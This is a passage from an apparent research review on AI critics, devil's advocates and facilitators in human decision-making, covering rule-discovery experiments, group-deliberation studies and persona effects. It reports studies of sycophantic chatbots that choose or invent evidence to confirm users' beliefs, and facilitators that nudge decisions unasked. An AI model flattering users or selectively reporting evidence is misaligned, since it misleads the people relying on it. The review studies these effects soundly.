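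Interviews suggest that this happened partly because the seniors gave little weight to messages from a program. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when the seniors ignored a counterargument that the AI had generated, but when the seniors ignored a message that the AI had rephrased, the junior who wrote it saw the group dismiss their own opinion and could hardly defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on, and they found it tiring to write to the AI while following the group chat. One complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

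The rephrasing also hid that the objection came from someone who held it, at least within the role. Authentic dissent is persuasive because the dissenter believes it, but the seniors saw only the output of a program set up to disagree. If a junior author of the tutoring paper presented her doubt about motivated pupils as a chatbot's suggestion, her colleagues might find it easier to dismiss for the same reason.

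These results come from 12 juniors with the private channel and 12 without it. The researchers never tested rephrased messages on their own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rephrasing from the effect of mixing it with the AI's own objections. The smaller experiment is probably half of the larger one, since the juniors' average for psychological safety with the counterarguments, 4.08, and its standard deviation are identical in both papers, and some of the quotations are nearly identical. The two papers therefore don't provide independent evidence that AI counterarguments please juniors.

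The decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Some juniors in both papers said the AI was hardly worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

### Facilitating a discussion and disagreeing with it

Many systems that put a model into a meeting do not ask it to disagree. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process interventions, such as keeping time, inviting quiet members to speak and summarising, from content interventions, which add the speaker's own judgements or information. A facilitator mostly makes process interventions, and in a meeting about the tutoring paper might ask the quietest author for her view. A devil's advocate mostly makes content interventions, and in the same meeting would attack the comparison between the two groups of pupils.

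*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of LLM facilitators in which groups of three helped to divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed the split for five minutes and then privately split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations. The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two kinds of facilitator with none. One kind mainly summarised the discussion, and the other watched for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement.

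Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement compared with having none. On a scale on which 100 is perfect agreement, the average score rose by 28.9 points during discussions with no facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the facilitator that watched for problems. More than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a score of 100, which left little room for improvement.

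This result provides little evidence about devil's advocates. Both facilitators in the second study were prompted not to introduce their own ideas. When the problem-spotting facilitator detected a hasty or unexplained agreement, it usually just checked that everyone really agreed (525 of 636 times), whereas a devil's advocate would have offered a reason to doubt the agreement. Consensus would also be a poor measure of an advocate's success, because an advocate who exposed a real problem might reduce consensus. More consensus does not mean a better decision either, because dividing money between orphans and rainforests has no correct answer.

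Participants in the second study tended to choose a round with a facilitator as their favourite, and many said the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. But when they rated each round separately, they felt no more heard with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5), and messages were no more evenly spread among the members.

The facilitators also seem to have changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more reasonable. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the result suggests a model can influence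 a decision without arguing for anything.

Experiments with a right answer give a clearer test of decision quality. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event in a hidden-profile task, where each member's own information favoured the same wrong city. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information but did not significantly improve their choices. Human facilitators, who were participants rather than professionals, did not improve them either.

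Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a system that combined facilitation and dissent. In their study, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty post, again with the information divided among members. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and intervened only if the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100. As devil's advocate, it named the group's favourite and made a case for another candidate. The only candidate ratings it had were those that members mentioned in the chat, and it was not told who the best candidate was.

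Without the system, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two conditions with it, one where everyone saw the same messages and one where each member received private ones. People's ratings of the discussion and their own workload did not differ significantly between groups with and without the system.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the devil's advocate, because the researchers didn't test any of the three interventions separately. Nearly everyone with the system received a summary, while 76% of people in the shared version and 56% in the private version saw a devil's-advocate message. The researchers also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading one remaining member in groups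 that had already found the right answer, which is closer to a facilitator's role than a devil's advocate's.

The task was also easier than the one Alsobay and colleagues used. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and one member's pointed to the right one. The airline experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had already shown that groups do far better when someone starts by favouring the best option. An assigned critic may keep a real disagreement going long enough for the right person to prevail, but still fail when everyone starts with the same mistake.

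A single author with a flawed draft is closer to the second situation. Research arguments also seldom have a known correct answer, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their system would help without one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) addresses that question by giving an AI opponent to designers, whose proposals can be better or worse but not simply correct.

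## An AI opponent compared with the same questions on paper

A simulated critic might help an author simply by asking good questions, which could work just as well on paper. The instruction to consider the opposite reduced bias without any opponent. To find out what an opponent adds, Han and Martelaro gave some designers an antagonistic AI agent and others a written guide based on the agent's instructions (*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*).

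### Three ways to revisit a proposal

The 45 participants, all design students, each spent about 90 minutes online redesigning a city's "311" website. Residents of American cities use these sites to report potholes, graffiti and other non-emergency problems, and city staff sort and resolve the reports. A feature that suits one group can easily hurt another. For example, a chatbot that handles every question saves staff time but doesn't help an elderly resident who only uses the telephone.

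Each student first spent 20 to 30 minutes putting ideas on a digital whiteboard. The researchers had randomly divided the students into three groups of 15. For the next 15 minutes, one group reviewed their own proposals without help, another read step-by-step guidance on finding conflicts among the people a design affects and thought aloud as they went, and the third faced the agent. Everyone then had 15 to 25 minutes to add, edit or delete ideas.

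The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and collected the student's notes, images and spoken thoughts during the first draft. It then posted four objections to the proposal, each from the viewpoint of a specific group, such as city staff worried about errors from an automated filter. Its instructions were to be confrontational and not to suggest fixes. The student labelled each objection as useful, not useful or something else, and could discard irrelevant ones, mark some decisions as settled and ask the agent to challenge others further. The agent used these choices to write four more objections.

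Eleven of the 15 students used this steering to protect ideas, including decisions to use a chatbot or other AI, from further attack. Steering can make criticism more relevant, but it also lets people shield the ideas they are most attached to. The tutoring paper's author might well have marked the comparison between the two groups of pupils as settled, which would have protected the one step that was wrong.

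### What the opponent added

| Result | Unaided review | Written steps | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |
| Ideas edited per student | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added per student | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas deleted by the whole group | 0 | 3 | 4 |

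The written steps and the AI opponent both raised reconsideration scores by the same amount over unaided review, 0.93 standard deviations. Both also led to more edits, by 0.95 standard deviations for the written steps and 1.45 for the opponent, but the difference between the two guided groups was not significant.

According to the paper's abstract, the agent led students to generate and discard more ideas than the written steps did. The results give little support for this. The difference in ideas added was not significant (p = 0.346), the difference in deletions was a single idea, and the students who worked unaided added the most ideas. The clearest effect on new ideas came from the written steps, which suppressed them. One student who followed the steps said that wondering whether stakeholders would approve "brought all those ideas down".

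Some evidence suggests that the opponent had more effect than the written steps. Only the students who faced it reported significantly more change in their design thinking than the unaided group, although the paper reports no test of the 1.2-point gap between the opponent and the written steps. Five students who faced the opponent rewrote an existing idea instead of just adding detail to it, compared with one who had the written steps and none who worked unaided. One of the five had proposed that the site automatically merge duplicate reports. When the agent objected that residents might feel their efforts were devalued, the student changed the design so that later reporters could add their names to the existing report. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate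 advantage for the opponent.

The agent also introduced more conflicting perspectives, including some that neither of the other groups reached. But for the agent's group, the researchers counted concerns in the agent's notes, while for the other two they counted concerns that students voiced. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can list more objections than a student thinks of in 15 minutes, which is useful but not surprising. Students generally agreed that the agent raised points they would not have thought of, but that doesn't show how seriously they considered them.

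Even if the opponent had clearly outperformed the written steps, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the steps were general and the agent's objections were about the student's own proposal. Any advantage might have come from the specific objections rather than from having an opponent. A group given eight tailored objections on paper, with no way to label them or steer the next round, would have helped separate these explanations.

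Nobody outside the experiment rated the proposals. The abstract reports that both guided groups made more "improvements", but these were edits, which can make a design worse. The students' own ratings of how well they had met the design goals did not differ significantly, ranging from 4.87 without help to 5.40 with the opponent. The experiment therefore shows that both kinds of guidance made students revise more, but not that either produced a better website.

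Students labelled about half the objections useful and a quarter not useful. One student found some objections stereotyped, and another felt discouraged because the agent had criticised every aspect of the design. On average, though, students rated working with the agent as enjoyable (5.13 out of 7). Several felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro regard that confidence as a risk, since objections invented by a model can't show how many residents hold them or how strongly.

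### Giving advice and asking questions

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, reports a much larger experiment on whether an AI assistant could reduce people's biases. The participants were 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no assistant, a second could choose to consult one, and a third had to send it a message before answering each question. A fourth group also had to message the assistant, but theirs was instructed to ask questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", instead of giving answers. All three groups with an assistant used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

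The four main scenarios each tested a well-known bias:

- **Sunk costs.** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room became available free. Without an assistant, having already paid a non-refundable $300 instead of $30 made them 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. Among people required to consult the advice-giving assistant, the gap was 16 points.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. If the passenger missed the flight anyway, people without an assistant were 32 points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time. Required advice cut this to 10 points.
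- **Anchoring.** People guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a random number. Seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the median guess by about 24,000 without an assistant, but by only about 2,000 with required advice.
- **The decoy effect.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Adding a print-only option at the same high price made people 10 points less likely to choose the cheap subscription without an assistant, and 30 points less likely with required advice.

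The assistant made the decoy effect worse, possibly because of a mistake in its reasoning. In BIT's tests, it could identify the print-only option as a way to push people towards the expensive bundle, and then still recommend the bundle as the logical choice. People who follow a model's advice can adopt its errors as well as its good judgement.

The assistant that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. It did make people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem (a dilemma about killing one person to save five) more consistent, but consistent answers aren't necessarily better. The result suggests that general questions may do little good even when a chatbot asks them. Someone about to pass up a free meeting room probably needs to be told specifically that the $300 can't be recovered either way.

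When BIT removed the assistant and gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy problems, no group did significantly better than the others. People seem to have used the advice without learning to recognise the bias. Similarly, an author who has fixed one draft with a simulated critic may be no better at spotting the same flaw in the next draft.

Uneven dropout weakens all of these comparisons. Of the people who started without an assistant, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those required to consult the advice-giving version and 65% of those given the questioning version. The people who gave up may have been the ones the assistant helped least. BIT calculated that some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

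The experiment also had no group that read static text, so a printed line such as "ignore money you can't get back" might have worked as well as the assistant's advice about the hotel. BIT's companion report, *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), recommends telling a chatbot to act as a "sceptical reviewer" or "devil's advocate", though the experiment tested neither role.

### Chatbots against written questionnaires

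Several experiments have included the written comparison that BIT left out, but their chatbots coached people or guided their reflection instead of arguing with them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked employed adults to set three career goals. Some first talked to an AI coach, some answered a written questionnaire on the same topics, and some had no support. Two weeks later, 323 of them rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with neither.

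Schimpf and colleagues found that the coach was significantly better than no support (by 0.33 standard deviations) but not significantly better than the questionnaire (by 0.08). The benefit seems to come mostly from answering the questions, but without the questionnaire for comparison, readers would have attributed it to conversation. The questionnaire's advantage over no support narrowly missed significance (p = 0.076), so how much of the benefit comes from the questions is uncertain. Immediately after use, people were much more willing to recommend the coach than the questionnaire, and a company that relied on such ratings would probably have concluded that the coach worked better.

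A chatbot may add little to written questions because people treat it like a form. In *Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026), 93 vocational students wrote about an experience at work. A chatbot asked some of them questions to help them plan and extracted key ideas from their answers. The others answered the same questions in text boxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the depth of students' writing rose from 0.29 to 0.45 with the chatbot and from 0.28 to 0.47 with the text boxes. Only three of the 45 students with the chatbot asked it a question, and all three wanted a term explained.

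*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that conversation can add something to written questions. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, 1,173 people spent seven minutes doing reflection exercises with a neutral chatbot, doing the same exercises in writing, or watching an unrelated video. The exercises asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The chatbot groups' discussions were 0.27 standard deviations better than those of the writing groups. The writing groups' discussions were no better than those of the video groups.

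The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. Li and colleagues suggest that people reflecting alone rehearse arguments for what they already believe, while a chatbot's follow-up questions interrupt this. Consistent with that explanation, people who did the written exercises held slightly more extreme views afterwards than those who watched the video. But the quality score measured how well people justified their positions and responded to others, not whether they were right. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against those of a different model and a sample of human judgements.

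Conversation can also have drawbacks. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from a trial in which young adults reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. The agent's challenges are unlikely to explain this. Although its prompt told it to ask "gently challenging" questions, it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns and praised them in about half.

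The people the agent pressed most often for a decision reported the most doubt. Nepal and colleagues think the pressure most likely caused the doubt, but the agent may have kept asking some people because they were already undecided. More than half of the people who used the agent were never challenged, yet without the transcripts the trial would have looked like a test of gentle challenge. An experiment on a simulated critic therefore has to check that the critic did challenge the people who used it.

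It also has to compare the critic with simpler aids, not just with no criticism. Chiang and colleagues compared their devil's advocates only with groups that had none, so a card reminding people to consider the defendant's whole profile might have worked as well. To test a critic on drafts like the tutoring paper, researchers could give some authors a checklist with questions such as "Could the two groups have differed before the programme began?", give others a printed list of the model's objections to their own draft, and have the rest argue with the model. If everyone had the same amount of time, the printed objections' advantage over the checklist would show how much it helps to tailor criticism to the draft, and any further gain from arguing would show how much an opponent adds.

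## A rule-discovery game with agreeing, disagreeing and independent chatbots

A critic that attacks an author's idea has to start from that idea. The author could instead look at evidence selected by someone who doesn't know what she believes. Batista and Griffiths compared these approaches in an online game where players tried to discover a rule. A chatbot gave players examples that agreed with their theory, contradicted it or were chosen independently of it. More players found the rule with the independently chosen examples than with either of the other kinds.

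### Wason's number puzzle

The game adapts a well-known puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. Most people guess something like "numbers going up by two" and test it with 8-10-12, which fits. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 1-7-23 would have fitted too.

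Only six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which conflicted with their earlier guesses. Those who got it wrong had tried fewer than four on average, and most of these fitted their guess. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set a student tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

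Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit a positive test strategy and argue that it is often sensible. Someone with a theory about who catches a rare disease will find its mistakes faster by examining the people it labels high-risk, many of whom will be healthy, than by looking for the disease among everyone else. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because every set that fits the students' rule, numbers going up by two, also fits his rule, numbers going up, so no example of their rule could disprove it.

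The tutoring paper would have the same problem if it cited other studies in which pupils who volunteered for tutoring improved more than pupils who did not volunteer. Every such study fits the paper's conclusion that tutoring works, but it also fits the explanation that keen pupils volunteer.

Batista and Griffiths changed the puzzle's rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had the chatbot, instead of the player, choose the sets. Players' mistakes could therefore come from the examples they received rather than from their own way of searching.

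### Why agreeable examples mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot that picks examples to suit the player would mislead even someone who reasoned perfectly. Their argument has four steps:

1. After seeing 2-4-6, the player gives each possible rule h a probability, p(h).
2. She tells the chatbot one rule, h\*. The model assumes that players name rules in proportion to their beliefs, so if they all consider a rule 70% likely, 70% of them name it.
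3. The chatbot replies with an example d that it draws from those h\* allows. The example therefore has probability p(d | h\*).
4. The player treats d as a new observation of the world and updates her belief in each rule by Bayes' theorem: p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / P(d). Here P(d) is the overall probability of the example, which is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) across all the rules.

The next step is to average the new beliefs over many players. Since the players' beliefs determined which rules they named, example d turns up with frequency P(d). That is also the denominator in step 4, so the two cancel:

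average new belief in h = sum over d of P(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / P(d)] = sum over d of p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h).

The last equality holds because the probabilities of all the examples under a given rule add up to 1. The average belief is therefore the same as it was before the conversation. The true rule doesn't appear in the calculation, so the players as a group can't have learned anything about it.

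Individual players' beliefs do change, however. Each player keeps seeing examples drawn from her own rule, so she grows more certain of it. If the chatbot drew its examples from the world instead, players would come to favour the rule that best predicted those examples. A player who had the true rule among her candidates would eventually become almost certain of it.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that the game uses only the even numbers from 2 to 100 and that the player is considering two rules. "Three evens rising by 2" allows 48 triples, from 2-4-6 to 96-98-100. "Any three evens", the true rule, allows 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000. The player thinks the narrow rule is 70% likely and the broad one 30%. She names the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 10-12-14. That triple has a probability of 1/48 under the narrow rule and 1/125,000 under the broad one, so her new odds are

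(70/30) × (1/48) / (1/125,000) ≈ 6,000 to 1

in favour of the wrong rule. A single example has taken her from 70% to 99.98%. If the chatbot had drawn a triple at random from the 125,000, it would have refuted the narrow rule 99.96% of the time.

Among 100 such players, about 70 would name the narrow rule and become nearly certain of it. The other 30 would name the broad rule, and almost all of them would receive a triple that refuted the narrow one. Average belief in the narrow rule would still be 70%, and the players who ended up right would do so because of their first guess. If players always named the rule they thought most likely, which seems more natural, all 100 would become nearly certain of the wrong rule.

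The argument depends on the assumption in step 4 that players treat the examples as independent evidence. If the player knew that the chatbot would find a triple to fit her guess whether or not the guess was right, 10-12-14 would be equally likely under both rules. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and her odds should stay at 7 to 3.

People often take selected evidence at face value. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that a substantial fraction of participants based their estimates only on the information in front of them, and that many of them did not think of the missing information.

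Warning people about the selection may not be enough. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right answer 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion and invents evidence if necessary. The user almost never became at least 99% certain of the wrong answer with an impartial chatbot, but did so in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

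Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the rate of false certainty but did not eliminate the effect of sycophancy, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. The informed user soon recognised constant flattery, but remained vulnerable when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies. Selected truths misled the informed user more than invented statements did, probably because the selection was harder to detect. These simulations don't show how often real people go wrong, but they do suggest that a chatbot can mislead an author even when every paper it cites exists.

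### What players did with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and paid them $1.10 each to play a game that took a median of 5.4 minutes. Each player saw the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed a second triple, and the player guessed and rated again. After a third triple, the player gave a final guess and rating.

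The researchers gave the chatbot one of five sets of instructions. If a player guessed "increases by 2", the confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming chatbot might show 2-8-14. Both triples fit the true rule. The random chatbot took even-number triples from a prepared list and ignored the guess. The agreeable chatbot praised the player's thinking but had no instructions about which triples to show. The default chatbot was told only to run the game.

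| Chatbot | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | between −56.8 and +9.5 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players with the random chatbot found the rule five times as often as those with the default one (p < 0.001). Players with the disconfirming chatbot also did better than those with the default, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test). The disconfirming chatbot's lead of 5.7 points over the confirming one was not significant (p = 0.143), so the experiment does not establish that opposing examples help more people find the rule than agreeing ones do.

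Batista and Griffiths do not report a direct test of the random chatbot against the disconfirming one, the most interesting comparison for anyone designing a critic. The published percentages correspond to 28 of 95 players and 14 of 99, and a simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. That is reasonably strong evidence, but the researchers did not preregister a prediction about this pair.

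The effects on confidence were much larger, with the confirming and disconfirming groups differing by about one standard deviation. Players who never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident with the confirming chatbot and 15.8 points less confident with the disconfirming one. Even with the random chatbot, about 70% of players didn't find the rule, but most of them must have realised this, since average confidence fell by more than half of the scale.

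Lower confidence is not always better, though. Confidence fell by 20.6 points across the disconfirming group but by only 15.8 among those who failed, which suggests that the players who found the right rule lost more. An author who feels less confident after a session with a hostile critic may have a better argument than before.

Uneven drop-out makes the results less certain. In the random group, 16.1% of players left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the most confused players left, the measured discovery rate for the random chatbot is too high. But it would still be about 25% if everyone in that group who gave no final answer had failed, so drop-out can't explain the gap between the random and default chatbots. Drop-out may also be a practical problem, because people can stop using a tool that keeps undermining their theories.

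Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves indistinguishably from one told to confirm the player's guess. Their evidence on confidence supports this better than their evidence on discovery. They treated discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is generous for a rate of 5.9%, and the disconfirming chatbot's rate also falls within it.

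The agreeable chatbot, which was instructed to flatter, did no worse than the default chatbot and possibly better, so flattery may not be what made the default unhelpful. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or may just continue in a way that fits what the user has said.

Models may also share the habit of Wason's students. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) analysed 1,200 rule-discovery games and found that models that relied more on positive tests were much more likely to fail. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes an earlier version of Wason's puzzle in which no model found the rule more than 26% of the time, even though models could test up to 30 triples. If models fail because of how they look for examples, telling a critic to be blunt would change its tone without improving its evidence.

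### Why independent examples did better than targeted ones

According to Batista and Griffiths, random triples worked because they made players deal with numbers that fitted the rule but violated their expectations. The disconfirming triples did that too, but only half as many players found the rule with them.

A likely reason is that a targeted counterexample can refute one guess without refuting a very similar one. A player who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "evens rising by 2" but can switch to "evens rising in equal steps". If the next triple is 2-4-10, she can switch again to "evens in increasing order", and the game ends there. A random triple such as 48-6-90 refutes all three guesses at once. Of the 125,000 possible triples in the worked example, only 19,600 are in increasing order, and only 600 of those rise in equal steps. The chance that two random triples would both fit "evens in increasing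 order" is about 2.5%.

Research on Wason's original puzzle also favours searching broadly over trying hard to disprove a guess. Vallée-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, point out that a student who wants to challenge "evens rising by 2" could try either 6-4-2 or 1-7-23. Neither fits the guess, but the experimenter would reject 6-4-2, as the student expected, and accept 1-7-23, which would show that the guess is wrong.

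In their own experiment, 62 students looked for the rule that determined which mixtures of three chemicals were lethal. Half wanted to kill plague-carrying rats, and the mixture 2-4-6 worked. The others wanted to cure elephant calves of a parasite, and 2-4-6 killed the calf. This second group had a practical reason to try something different, though nobody had told them to disprove anything. They tested 12.3 mixtures on average, compared with 7.5 for the first group, and 16 of 31 found the rule, compared with 8 of 31.

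Telling people to disprove their guesses does not always help them find the rule. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, used an even broader rule, "the three numbers must be different". People told to disconfirm their guesses proposed more triples that conflicted with those guesses, but did not do significantly better. In a second experiment, Gorman and colleagues asked people to find two rules, one for "Dax" triples and one for "Med" triples, which were all the rest. Of these people, 88% succeeded, compared with 21% of a control group. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* reports usual success rates of about 20% with one rule to find and over 60% with two.

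The two-rule version works without any opposition, because people looking for examples of the second rule in their usual way also discover where the first one stops. The tutoring paper's author could similarly ask a model which pupils improve without tutoring, as well as which improve with it. An answer to the first question would probably mention motivation, which a critique of her sample size or her exam might miss. She could also imitate the random chatbot by asking, before she reveals her own conclusion, what studies of after-school tutoring have found. Both ideas are extrapolations from number puzzles, and no experiment on research drafts supports either.

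### How far the game applies to research

The random chatbot had a list of examples known to fit the true rule, an advantage that no critic of a research paper has. The disconfirming chatbot's triples also had to fit that rule. A model that criticises the tutoring paper doesn't know whether tutoring works, so its counterexamples may be wrong, and the published studies it draws on are not a random sample of the facts. Also, any even triple gives information about the hidden rule, but most facts about schools have no bearing on whether the two groups of pupils were comparable. Targeted criticism may therefore be worth more in research than it was in the game.

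Klayman and Ha list three ways in which rule-discovery puzzles simplify real inquiry: the feedback is always accurate, only one rule counts as correct, and a rule that is nearly right counts as wrong. In research, a claim that is true but too narrow can still be worth publishing. Many research claims are too broad, and the cases they cover can expose the error. If the tutoring author claimed that tutoring raises marks everywhere, an honest chatbot that looked only at places with tutoring programmes could still refute her by finding one town where tutoring hadn't raised marks.

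Players had also held their theories for only a few seconds and had nothing to lose by abandoning them. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for deeply held political or social opinions, and the same is true for an argument that someone has spent a year developing. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that the default chatbot was worse than random examples but not that it was worse than thinking alone.

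Conlon and Schwardmann did include people without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. The chatbot favoured each user's initial leaning, yet people who had used it ended up closer together than people who had not, by 0.22 standard deviations. If people had taken the slanted advice at face value, it should have pushed those with opposite leanings further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not significantly increase the gap compared with having no chatbot.

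Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect a chatbot to flatter them and correct for it, which contradicts the assumption in step 4. Consistent with this, the advice made choices converge more among people who use AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. But the chatbots also gave users different information. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot still mentioned facts and arguments against the user's leaning, and choices converged more when it mentioned a larger share of them. The confirming chatbot in the number game showed only triples that fitted the guess, so even a player who suspected flattery had no evidence from which to work out the true rule.

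## Whether a model keeps to a critical role, and what the role adds

The disconfirming chatbot in the number game had to contradict the player only twice. An author who types "act as a hostile referee" needs the model to stay critical through a long argument about a draft, and needs the role to improve the model's objections.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether the character a model plays affects how readily it agrees with users. They wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, from a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories to a monk who prays for the world's suffering. Thirteen small open models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), played every character.

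The researchers measured agreeableness with 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Each model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each statement described each character. The models then responded in character to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics. In one example, the user says schools should abolish grades and presses the model to agree. Agreement scored 1, disagreement 0, and partial agreement or disagreement 0.5.

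In nine of the thirteen models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more. Their correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.87, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising line. The table gives average agreement scores for six of the models.

| Model | Correlation | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
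| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The correlation of 0.87 measures how closely the scores follow a line, not how steep the line is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the more agreeable half of the characters scored only 0.08 higher than the other half. Having a character made a bigger difference than how agreeable the character was, since the same model scored 0.36 with no persona. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half agreed with users less than the model did with no persona.

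Giving a model a character seems to make it less eager to please, which would help anyone who wants a critic, but the experiment treated every disagreement as an absence of sycophancy. A character who rejected every opinion would get a perfect score, and the researchers did not check whether characters who disagreed with an opinion would also disagree with its opposite. The characters may also have disagreed because of their own views, since a monk and a private equity partner, for example, presumably differ about wealth regardless of how eager they are to please.

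The results are weak evidence about today's leading models. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the experiment, showed the reverse pattern, and the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything, whatever character it was given. Shah and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and the strength of the effect, so there is no trend to extrapolate to larger models. The experiment does show that details of a character can affect its verdicts, and Parikh's test of 106 newer models showed that small changes in wording still affect how readily a model agrees. An author who asks for a "kind but rigorous" referee may get a milder review because of the word "kind". She can check by deleting it and running the prompt again.

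### Objecting to everything

A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, played thirteen reviewers in *ReviewerToo* and judged 1,963 conference submissions, of which the conference had accepted 893. One persona had instructions to lean towards rejection, another had instructions to lean towards acceptance, and a default persona had neither.

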